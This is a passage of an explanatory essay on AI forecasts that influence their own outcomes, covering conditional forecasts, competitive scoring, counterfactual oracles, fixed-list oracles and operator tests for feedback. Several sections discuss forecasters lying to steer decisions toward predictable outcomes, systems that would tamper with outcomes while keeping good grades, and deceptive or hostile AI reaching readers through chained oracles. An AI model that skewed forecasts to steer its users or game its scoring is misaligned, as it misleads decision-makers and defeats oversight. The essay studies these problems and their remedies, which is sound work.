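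*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example of a condition that is too vague. A diner asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. A low forecast for one restaurant could lead them to order something cheap there, which they then don't enjoy. Asking about particular dishes would reduce this influence.

### Steering the decision

A forecaster making conditional forecasts can also lie about one option so that the decision-maker picks another that is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, so drivers take Route B, where the forecasts are accurate, and nobody finds out whether Route A would have been clear.

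In a 2010 example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a company will run whichever of two adverts is forecast as more likely to succeed. Advert A has a 50% chance of success, and advert B has 25%. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the company runs A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company runs B. The expected score improves to about 0.19, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The lie halves the company's chance of success, but the company can check only the forecast for B, which was honest.

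Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring rule can't solve this problem in general. If one forecaster rates the options and the decision-maker always takes the one that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both honest forecasts and the best choice. Boeken and colleagues proved a related result for decision-makers who may respond to forecasts in other ways. There, even the forecast for the chosen option can be dishonest.

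In one of two solutions that Chen, Kash and colleagues studied, the decision-maker chooses at random, giving every option some chance, so that any lie might be tested. The scoring then has to give more weight to rarely chosen options. If the company runs B only once in 100 times, the forecaster's score on B has to count 100 times as much. A company can choose adverts at random, but a hospital could hardly withhold a vital treatment at random to keep its forecaster honest.

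The other approach is to ask the expert to recommend an action. In a later version by Oesterheld and Conitzer, the expert's reward depends on how good the result is for the decision-maker, who must therefore put a value on every possible result in advance.

Boeken and colleagues suggest grading the forecaster only on its error. The expected Brier score also includes the unpredictability of the outcome, which rewards the forecaster for choosing predictable outcomes. With several similar cases, the decision-maker can estimate the error separately and remove that reward. The method needs at least two cases of each action that people take, so it suits frequent decisions, such as placing adverts, better than rare ones, such as going to war.

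### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy is to hire at least two forecasters and subtract the average score of the others from each one's score. If a lie leads the company to run an easily predicted advert, every forecaster's score improves equally, so the liar gains nothing.

Suppose one forecaster says that advert A has a 20% chance of success, and the other honestly says 50%. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the company believes the more favourable forecast for each advert, so it runs A. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar loses by 0.09. If both forecasters say 20%, either one can gain 0.09 by switching to the honest 50%. A forecaster who exaggerates by giving B a 90% chance also loses, because the company runs B and the forecaster scores 0.42 worse than an honest rival.

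Hudson proves that this works for any number of options if all the forecasters know the true chances. In any equilibrium, meaning a situation where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker takes the best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule does this while treating all outcomes, options and forecasters alike. Developers are therefore unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

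Hudson illustrates the problem with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it.

| What the hospital asks for | Best-scoring answer | Extra care? | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 70% | No | 90% |
| Forecasts with and without extra care, from one forecaster | Over 90% with, 90% without | No | 90% |
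| The same pair from two forecasters, scored against each other | 20% with, 90% without | Yes | 20% |

A single forecast of 70% scores best because it is the highest figure that doesn't trigger the extra care, and so the closest to the resulting 90% risk of death. Given a pair of forecasts, the hospital picks whichever option seems safer. A lone forecaster can improve its expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09 by making the extra care look useless, because the outcome is easier to predict when the risk of death is 90% than when it is 20%.

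Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true chances, and a simulated decision-maker usually chose the actions that the forecasts made look best. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing this choice. Models with ordinary scoring became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With the competitive scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving.

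In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the steering further and faster than removing the reward for it. Competition between identical forecasts worked no better than removing the reward.

The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that all forecasters have the same information. Real forecasters make different mistakes, and a company that always believes the more favourable forecast will tend to choose options that somebody has overrated. Hudson shows that a decision-maker with two forecasters can average their forecasts instead, given a standard assumption about the decision-maker's preferences. The method also gives only a weak incentive for honesty about options that nobody takes, though a very large lie would let a rival profit. It removes the reward for steering,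 but it wouldn't stop two AI systems from skewing their forecasts in the same direction if both favoured the same outcome for some other reason.

### Why a conditional forecast may not show cause and effect

An honest conditional forecast can still mislead a decision-maker. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if their victory does no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 could both help them win and continue into 2027.

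Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy the next year is 70% after a bad one and 20% after a good one. The correct conditional forecasts of a bad economy are then about 53% if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses. A voter might conclude that the opposition would harm the economy, but in this example the result of the election makes no difference. If a coin toss decided the winner, the chance would be 45% either way. (These numbers are invented.)

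FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a more extreme case. The company, which sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model's estimate was about 62% if the United States passed a law pausing the training of advanced AI before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance, and its explanation was that Congress would pass it only after some great shock, which would make large damages more likely. The explanation didn't suggest that the pause itself would cause a disaster.

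This kind of correlation can also restore the feedback. Suppose officials order distancing if either the published forecast or their own hospital reports are alarming, and the reports are alarming 20% of the time. With distancing, the chance of many infections is 50% when the reports are alarming and 10% when they are not. After an alarming forecast, officials always order distancing, so the chance of many infections with distancing is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, which is 18%. After a reassuring forecast, they order it only when the reports are alarming, so the chance with distancing is 50%.

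The right answer to "How likely are many infections if officials order distancing?" therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects infections only through the order. Under Boeken and colleagues' theorem, this is an open path, because the hospital reports are linked to both the order and the outcome. If the question is instead what would happen if a coin toss decided whether to order distancing, the answer for distancing is 18% whatever the forecaster publishes.

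FutureSearch tries to get causal answers by limiting the questions it accepts. Each must concern a decision that one specific person will make soon and can't easily reverse, and that person must supply the background. Awarding a grant usually meets all these conditions. The company's prompt tells the AI to imagine that it is in the room with the decision-maker and will influence the decision, and to forecast each option separately, including how other people would react. FutureSearch says this seems to work as well as advice from a great human forecaster, but it bases that judgement on reading the AI's reasoning and reports no test against outcomes.

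Another approach is to add other possible causes to the condition, such as whether the economy was already bad. Ten yes-or-no causes produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. According to Alexander, at least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

### How good is AI at "what if" questions?

The Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did worse on conditional questions. Alexander, who reports the finding, says the systems didn't seem to fully understand the concept. In November 2026, experts at the institute expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump, but wouldn't guess whether AI was better or worse than an average smart person. They planned to have a better measure within a few months.

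No newer results on conditional questions seem to have appeared by early December. Wilson reported on 1 December that professionals and AI systems nearly tied in overall tournament scores, but this doesn't show whether the gap on conditional questions has closed.

Real events can't fully settle the matter, because only one course of events ever happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict its later state. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing and let the new version play on, then score the "what if" forecast against what happens.

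The paper tested two changes to a game: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. For all nine models and both changes, telling the model about the change brought its forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the altered game. The gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062 on the paper's measure.

In a separate, less encouraging check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the plain questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. With the real change of government, its score worsened to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the change itself and not just to the word "if", but it doesn't show that the model predicted the effects of the change well.

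The researchers call these tests demonstrations, and the models they used are no longer the newest. The civilisations in the game follow simple programmed rules and never read the forecasts, so the game can test whether an AI understands what a change would cause, but not whether it understands its own influence.

Conditional forecasts must also be consistent with the overall forecast. The overall chance of an outcome must lie between its chances with and without the condition. In the example of the law pausing AI training, Claude's figures imply an overall chance of disaster of 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8%, or about 9%. If Claude had said 20% when asked directly for the overall chance, at least one of its answers would have been wrong.

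*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured this sort of inconsistency in forecasts about share returns. It calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. The models were substantially inconsistent, especially when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details could make the inconsistency about ten times as large. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* says that its system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. That may help, but two consistent forecasts can both be wrong.

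Organisations are already using AI to answer these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks, updated every week. The institute also asks the models how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

### Three rewritten questions

An investor might ask, "Will this carmaker's share price be above $110 in June?" Adding a condition would not remove the feedback, because traders could still act on the forecast whether or not the condition is met. The investor also needs to ask about the business instead of its share price, as advised earlier: "Suppose a coin toss decides whether the government ends its electric-car subsidy in March. How many cars will the company sell next quarter if the subsidy ends, and how many if it continues?" The coin toss is there so that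 the AI doesn't treat the government's decision as a clue about how well cars are already selling.

A defence ministry could replace "Will our neighbour attack this year?" with "How likely is an attack by 31 December if we send two brigades to the border next week, and how likely if we send none? Include the neighbour's reaction to the troops, and assume that nobody outside this office will see your answer." The last assumption stops the answer from affecting events through publication only if the ministry keeps the answer secret. If the ministry put the question to two AI systems to compare their accuracy, it would see only one outcome, which would be little evidence of which system was better.

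Instead of "Will I finish my degree?", a student could ask, "How likely am I to finish if I study four evenings a week until June, and how likely if I study only one? Here are my marks so far." The student makes the decision, supplies the background and can start this week. Specifying the number of evenings also removes most of the answer's influence through effort, because a student who was discouraged and studied less would move from the first case to the second. The answer could still affect how well they concentrate on those evenings and how confident they feel in the exam.

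## Does it help to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer?

In the previous section, the defence ministry told the AI to assume that nobody outside one office would see the answer. An unread-answer forecast is a forecast of what would happen if nobody at all saw it. The bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p has a 20% chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing, so its unread-answer forecast is 20%.

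If an AI system is scored on what happens after its answer is published, it has little reason to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a scoring method that gives it a reason. An AI system that only answers questions is called an oracle, and they call one trained with this method a counterfactual oracle.

### Scoring only the hidden answers

Each question goes through the same steps:

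1. Someone asks about a quantity that a computer can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The system makes its forecast.
3. A random draw decides whether anybody will see it.
4. Usually people do see it, and the system's reward is zero whatever happens.
5. Occasionally the operator hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic program waits for the outcome and grades the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

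The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the forecast, F is the outcome, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 if the forecast stays hidden and 0 if people read it. A published forecast gets no reward, so the best forecast is the expected value of F given that nobody reads o. In the graded cases the outcome doesn't change with the forecast, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty.

Suppose again that the bank with three correct forecasts has a 10% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. A forecast of 100% got the best Brier score when published forecasts counted, but if only hidden forecasts count, it scores 0.90 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 (lower is better). *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the same point in a diagram with two copies of the world. The copy in which people read the answer has no arrow leading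 to the reward, so the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts disappears.

Scoring hidden answers to live questions also penalizes a model that allows for its readers. On historical questions, as the second section explained, such a model does as well as one that ignores its readers. On a live question about the simpler bank, it forecasts 40%. If the operator then hides that forecast, the chance of a run is 20%, and the model's expected score is 0.20, which is worse than the 0.16 that a forecast of 20% would get. Hudson and Treutlein note that training on hidden answers could therefore produce a different forecaster from training on historical data.

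The random draw that decides whether to hide a forecast must come after the forecast, and the system must be unable to predict the result, as Wei Dai (2019) stresses in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. If a newspaper hid only the forecasts on its dullest questions, the system would learn from those questions alone, and its graded forecasts would be no guide to its forecasts about banks.

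Grades still don't show everything a system has learned. In comments under the same essay, Wei Dai came to accept that a system willing to tamper with the outcome would get the same grades as one that never would, until it found a chance to do so.

### Twenty-six invented companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the method on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been with a hidden forecast, plus 60% of the public forecast. The network's only input was the company's identity, and it learned only from hidden forecasts.

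The adviser's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read them.

The trained network forecasts a profit of 6 for the company that makes 6 if nobody reads the forecast. Once investors read it, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low by 1.8. A forecast of 10.5 would still be correct after publication, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network has no incentive to steer the company towards any particular profit, but its forecast is wrong once published.

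By the earlier formula, a forecast that assumes nobody will read it misses by the slope times the surprise once people do. (The company's figures fit a slope of 0.6 and investors who had expected a profit of 3.) The miss was 5.4 points for the student on the evening course, and would be 0.8 points in an election with the same surprise and a slope of 0.04. Such forecasts are therefore least accurate where feedback is strong, which is also where a system scored on published answers has the most to gain from steering the outcome.

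### Is it the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, thinks this is a poor question to ask because anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, and whoever asked already knew it would be. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast describes a situation they aren't in.

That is a serious objection for an investor, who wants to know the actual profit. It matters much less when the forecast is a warning. In the Covid example, the forecast that assumes nobody will read it is that many infections are certain. It stops being true once officials read it and act, but it tells them what would happen if they did nothing. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask about future risks generally want answers that will become false because people act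 on them.

Doctors, too, often need to know what the risk would be if nobody read the prediction. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors who treat more intensively when the predicted risk is higher. A prediction of 30% could be a fixed point, because the doctors would respond with a mild treatment that brings the patient's risk to 30%. A prediction of 50%, the risk if no score guides the treatment, would have prompted them to do more.

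Heitzig proposes giving a range instead. For a simple probability question, and under an assumption about how readers respond, the range runs from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly correcting the forecast for its own effect. For the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the range is 20% to 40%. The chance of a run stays within that range whichever figure in it depositors adopt. A rule fixed in advance determines the range, so the system does not choose it.

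But the rule can leave out correct forecasts. For the bank with three correct forecasts, it gives only 10%, since that is already the chance when nobody publishes anything. A variant that includes all three gives 10% to 90%, which would hardly help a depositor. Both versions also require the system to predict how people would react to answers it has never given.

### How many answers must stay hidden?

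If an operator hides one answer in 100, the system needs 50,000 questions to learn from 500. Hiding more speeds up the learning but leaves more people without an answer. The operator must also be able to check every hidden answer. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

The closest practical counterpart to this question comes from hospitals that retrain a risk score on patients whose treatment the score influenced. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score for a random group of patients, treating them according to ordinary best practice, and training the next version only on them. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them.

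Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Each additional hidden patient loses the benefit of the score but makes the next version more accurate for everyone else. The total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where n is the number of hidden patients out of N, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score came from n cases. Using published figures and synthetic data, they estimated that the best choice was to hide about 10,300 of 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6%. A second method of estimation gave about 13,300. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact choice matters little.

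Small services would have to hide a larger share of their answers. If the score improves with data at the usual rate, the best number to hide grows only with the square root of the population. A hospital network with 4,000 pregnancies would have to hide the answers for about 1,000 of them, or a quarter. A government asking whether its neighbour will attack has only one case, and it would probably not agree to leave that answer unread.

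Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that withholding scores looks ethically doubtful, but argue that the alternative is often worse, because a score trained on its own effects is inaccurate for everybody. This argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. Doctors who have used a score for years may also guess a withheld one, so the researchers suggest assigning some doctors only to patients without scores.

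### When somebody else answers the question

People who don't get an answer will be tempted to ask again. If they put the same question to a second system, the first system's forecast has to account for the second's answer. Suppose a company's profit would be 6 if nobody read a forecast, and the operator hides the first system's forecast. A newspaper then gets a forecast of 6 from another system and prints it. This raises the profit to 7.8, which is what the first system should have forecast. If the second system also accounts for the first, the two forecasts settle only at 10.5, the fixed point that hiding the forecast was meant to avoid, as with the two semiconductor forecasters described earlier.

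For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question after hiding an answer. This rule is hard to enforce. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to want an answer to every question, and so to rephrase any question whose answer was hidden and try again. Rival companies could in principle use one shared random draw to decide whether to hide all their systems' forecasts on a topic, but no single company can arrange that, and human analysts would still publish theirs.

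### Hiding the answer only in the imagination

Holtman describes a version in which people always get an answer. The system uses real events to learn how the world works. To answer a question, it models a world where people find the screen blank, works out which answer would be most accurate there, and displays that answer in the real world.

The real screen was never blank, so the system has no examples of what people do when they get no answer. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people asked about something else. If the newspaper published only a weather forecast on Tuesday, its readers got no forecast about the bank that day, and their behaviour shows roughly what they would do if a bank forecast went unread. This is a reasonable substitute, but the operator can't check how good it is without some forecasts that were truly hidden. The second-oracle problem also remains, because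 people in the imagined world may respond to a blank screen by asking another system.

Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a language model to predict a world in which people ignore its forecasts. Ignoring valuable forecasts would be odd, so a good predictor would infer a reason for it. For example, if asked about a bank in a month when nobody reads financial forecasts, the model might infer that the internet has failed and raise its estimate of the chance of a bank run. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the model would infer that a deceptive AI has already taken control.

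They prefer asking the model to assume that people promised in advance to ignore its answer if a certain random number came up, and that it did. Such a promise is not strange, so nothing else about the world has to be unusual. Even then, the model may not treat the number as random.

A world in which nobody read the answer would still contain the loops described earlier, in which AI systems predict one another's forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that the question probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI. They are generally pessimistic about asking only what would happen if people ignored the model's output.

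Imagining a world without powerful AI avoids the loops, but that world may be too different from ours to be useful. A forecast of semiconductor prices that leaves out the demand for AI chips would help a chip maker little. Hudson and Treutlein add that nobody knows how to train a system for such a world, because no real question resolves in one. They suggest instead imagining that a simple program with fixed probabilities has answered in the system's place. For the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a program that always said 20% would lead the system to forecast 30%. This keeps the imagined world close to the real one, although somebody has to choose the program.

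### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative is to let people read every answer but limit what the answers can be. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" picks from a short list that people have checked beforehand, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of 26 companies. If the question is which company's shares will do best this week, the system could score 1 for naming the best performer, 0.96 for the second best, and 0 for the worst.

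A short list prevents the system from composing a persuasive argument or choosing an alarming phrase, but it doesn't remove the feedback, because naming a company may still lead investors to buy its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer, or at least those that are "top answer preserving", as defined earlier.

A list can't easily separate harmful forecasts from useful ones either. If the newspaper's system had to choose between 10%, 60% and 90% for the bank with three correct forecasts, 10% and 90% would still get equal scores. The editors could remove 90% from the list, but then the system couldn't warn anyone about a bank that really was about to fail.

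Lists also grow quickly when people combine answers. Two answers from lists of 32 items make 1,024 possible pairs, which perhaps nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke would grade each answer separately before asking the next question, so that the system gains nothing by giving an answer that sets up a later one.

Some questions need a comparison before anyone can grade the answer. Suppose a charity asks an AI which research project to fund. If it funds only the project the AI names, it can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the AI for how much better its choice does. Since both projects get money, funding alone can't give the AI's choice an advantage. The judges might still favour that project if they know the AI chose it, so the charity shouldn't tell them.

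### A contest for good questions

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to these two kinds of system. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* announces the winners and shows what one experienced judge valued. Nobody built the systems, so the entries are thought experiments.

Wei Dai won the $350 prize for hidden-answer questions. The best entries in this group asked the system to predict the results of difficult human work, so that people could have those results early. In one of Dai's proposals, the system predicts the best posts that will appear on a research forum over some future period if nobody sees the prediction. When the operator hides the prediction, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how similar the prediction was to those posts. When the operator shows the prediction, readers should get roughly what people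 would have written anyway. Another participant asked what would happen if an AI had written some of those posts to manipulate their readers. Dai suggested using a private forum instead.

Dai also proposed predicting future news to prepare for disasters, but pointed out that training would never reward the system for predicting a disaster that destroyed the grading program, because there would be no grade. The lack of warnings about the worst disasters could then give people a false sense of security.

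Two entries shared the $350 prize for systems that choose their answer from a fixed list. In William_S's entry, people list possible criticisms of a plan and the system picks one. They examine that criticism and another chosen at random, and reward the system if its choice was more useful. In Dai's entry, the system picks a place where police should look for evidence of a serious crime.

Both questions are about where to look for something that already exists, which is a sensible way to limit feedback. An AI doesn't create a flaw in a plan by pointing to it. The crime question limits feedback less well, because police find more crime where they search harder, as in the example of the faulty "hotspot" software. William_S's random comparison guards against this, and the police could search random places too.

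Armstrong gave half of the remaining $300 to a participant who had found a flaw. If a system predicts what people will write next week, and those people will be able to consult a system that looks another week ahead, each prediction can pass on part of the next one. Text from far in the future, perhaps including text that a hostile AI would write, could then reach readers today. Operators could prevent this by never letting the forecast periods overlap, but everyone with such a system would have to cooperate.

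### Telling a chatbot that nobody will read its answer

A user can't retrain a chatbot but can add "assume nobody reads this" to a question, which changes only the prompt. The random draw works because it changes which answers earn a reward, and Bengio and colleagues also rely on changes to training. If training has already led a chatbot to favor answers that make outcomes predictable, adding a sentence to the prompt doesn't undo that training.

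The sentence may still help with a simpler problem by telling a chatbot whether the user wants a forecast that allows for readers' reactions. For the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the chatbot should then give 20% instead of 40%. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether the instruction has this effect on a deployed chatbot.

Related findings give reasons for doubt. In the road experiment described earlier, one sentence about other drivers greatly changed GPT-5.4 mini's choices but made its trips longer. A model may also be unable to set aside something it knows when a prompt tells it to. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the failure to forecast the inflation of 2021, notes that a language model can't fully reproduce a forecast from before an event if its training data included later analysis of that event. The comparison is loose, because ignoring readers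 is a different task from forgetting history.

Researchers could test this properly by keeping some answers hidden. They could ask a chatbot a few hundred similar questions, with and without the instruction to assume nobody will read the answer, then publish a random half of the forecasts and compare both versions with what happened. If the instruction works, the forecasts made with it should match the outcomes in the unpublished half.

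## How can an operator detect feedback and decide what to release?

An operator is whoever runs an AI adviser and controls who sees its answers, such as a chatbot company or a newspaper that prints AI forecasts. Operators can estimate the feedback by multiplying reach, response and leverage. If their adviser answers many similar questions, they can also measure the feedback.

Simply comparing students who heard "you will finish" with students who heard "you won't" is misleading. As with the lender's records, the forecasts may have caused any gap, or the adviser may have known which students were doing well. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) solves this problem by assigning forecasts at random, as a drug trial assigns pills. A coin toss decides whether each person hears "yes" or "no", so the two groups are alike on average in everything but the forecast. If their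 outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, the forecasts caused the difference. An operator can run this test before training a model, because the forecasts come from the coin toss.

### How many people the test needs

Let a₀ be the share of people for whom the event happens after a forecast of "no", and a₁ the share after a forecast of "yes". If the operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the estimated minimum number of people in each group is

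N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²].

In the formula, 3.841 is the threshold that the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two groups, has to reach. If the shares are 50% and 60%, the top of the fraction is 0.99 and the bottom is 0.02, so N is about 190. If they are 50% and 52%, the difference is one-fifth as large and N is about 4,800, roughly 25 times as many people.

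An operator who plans a test with these numbers will miss the effect about half the time, because the formula gives the group size at which the average result equals the threshold. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detection, which requires groups about twice as large.

| Chance of the outcome in the two groups | People per group for even odds of detection | People per group for an 80% chance |
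|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 190 | 390 |
| 50% and 55% | 770 | 1,570 |
| 50% and 52% | 4,800 | 9,800 |

For the same reason, finding no effect doesn't prove there is none. With 1,000 people in each group and outcomes near 50%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points but would usually miss a difference of two. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the settings that a test can't resolve with a given budget "regions of indistinguishability".

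Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a fashion website that had placed some recommended clothes at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the complete men's records, position affected clicks. But the test detected the effect in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records and 9% of samples of 10,000, because the effect was tiny and clicks were rare. A position on a page is also not much like a forecast. Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset collected specifically to study this kind of feedback.

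The test can also miss a strong influence that encourages some people and discourages others, if the opposing effects cancel out. The operator can test each subgroup separately, but then needs enough people in each one.

### Where random forecasts are acceptable

Low-stakes personal advice suits the test well. A fitness app may have thousands of users who ask whether they will go running tomorrow. The operator learns the outcome within a day, and a wrong forecast does little harm. The operator should still get users' consent, since a coin toss will decide which forecast they see.

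The app can randomise whether people see its honest forecast, so that nobody is given a baseless one. For the students on the evening course, seeing the honest forecast raised the chance of finishing from 50% to 55.4%. The operator would need about 1,300 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. This design measures the effect of releasing the forecast, which is what the operator wants to know. But a course takes months and a degree takes years, so the operator must either wait or rely on the students who finish or drop out early, who may not be typical.

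In medicine, a random forecast of death could lead doctors to stop treating a patient who would have lived. Fybish and Susnjak describe alternatives that don't change patients' care, such as tracking a model's errors separately for each kind of patient, but these rely on strong assumptions about what causes what. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that using a predictive model at all may be inappropriate if an effect is too subtle to detect without unacceptable drawbacks and no other method can detect it. That seems too strict for subtle but harmless effects, but it is reasonable where a shift of two points means many deaths.

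An operator can't run the test on a single election, because it happens only once. Pooling elections hardly helps. With a slope of 0.04, forecasts 20 percentage points apart change the chance of winning by 0.8 points, and detecting that would take about 60,000 elections in each group.

### Substitutes for the test

An operator who has to give everyone an answer can still vary the timing. A newspaper group could publish forecasts of local house prices in a randomly chosen half of its towns this month and in the other half next month, and compare prices between the two groups before the second set of forecasts comes out. The comparison weakens if people in the second group of towns read the first group's newspapers.

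Operators can also compare forecasts that people read with forecasts that nobody read. Suppose events with a forecast of 70% happen 70% of the time when the forecast stays unread and 78% of the time when people read it. That difference suggests self-fulfilling feedback only if the two sets of questions are alike, and they may not be, because people tend to read about the most dramatic ones. Choosing at random which forecasts to publish solves this problem. Rasooly and Rozzi did something similar when they moved the prices of randomly chosen prediction markets. They randomised across questions instead of people, which is the only option when everyone sees the same price.

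Logs of who opened a forecast, and what they did next, are easier to collect but prove less. If a depositor reads a forecast and then withdraws money, the forecast may not be the reason. Logs are better at ruling feedback out. If nobody who could affect the outcome saw the forecast in time, and it didn't leak, then it didn't influence the outcome. Prediction markets will soon have better records. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a US rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities, and will move these markets' contracts to the reporting system for futures from 29 January 2027. Investigators could then compare the time of a forecast with the trades that followed it. Logs of personal questions are much more sensitive, since an employer, for example, would want to know who had asked about resigning.

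### Limiting who reads the answer, and when

No published trial appears to compare ways of releasing AI forecasts, so the evidence comes from theory and from related cases.

Restricting a forecast's audience limits how many people can react to it. If only the regulator sees a forecast of a bank run, depositors can't react to it, although the regulator still can. The reaction to *Mad Money* supports this, because share prices jumped more when more wealthy households were watching. But secrecy gives the chosen readers an advantage over everyone else, which is a serious problem with market forecasts. It also stops outsiders from checking the forecaster's record, and a secret forecast that leaks may cause more alarm than one the operator published.

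Waiting to release a forecast until nobody can change the outcome removes the feedback completely. The forecast is then useless for planning, but it can still count towards the forecaster's record if the operator can prove its date. One way to do this is to publish a hash of the forecast in advance, which is a short code calculated from the text that will no longer match if anyone alters a word. The operator should add random characters to the text before hashing it, because otherwise a reader could calculate the hash for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

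Shortening the forecast horizon, as some Covid forecasters did, reduces feedback only if people's reactions take time to affect the outcome. Traders react within minutes, so a forecast of a small company's opening share price tomorrow may affect that price more than a forecast for next year would affect next year's price.

### Changing what the answer contains

A range, such as the 20% to 40% that Heitzig's method gives for the simpler bank, may provoke a weaker reaction than a single number. This seems untested, and frightened readers may notice only the 40%. The evidence that format matters in general is better. In Westwood and colleagues' voting game, win probabilities reduced turnout, while forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect.

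Operators can also state the reaction they have assumed, as in "40%, if this appears on the front page and depositors respond as we expect; 20% if nobody reads it." Readers can then see what the number means and check the assumption later, but the statement doesn't reduce the feedback. The main risk is that readers will react to the statement too. In the road experiment, a warning about other drivers led copies of one AI model into a jam, while people who got the same warning divided almost evenly between the roads. Operators should be more careful with such statements when software will read the forecast and act on it.

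When several forecasts would be correct, the operator can show them all and explain how they differ, as suggested earlier for the student who might stop studying. This is riskier for the bank with three correct forecasts, because "10% if depositors stay calm, 90% if they panic" still associates the bank with a frightening number. The operator also needs to know the response function fairly well to find the correct forecasts.

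An operator can instead choose between models at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that there is always a stable random mixture of models, meaning one that retraining on the results would not change, and that there is an efficient way to find it. This helps a service that makes thousands of predictions more than it helps an individual depositor, who sees one figure and doesn't learn that others were possible.

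### Several models, or no answer

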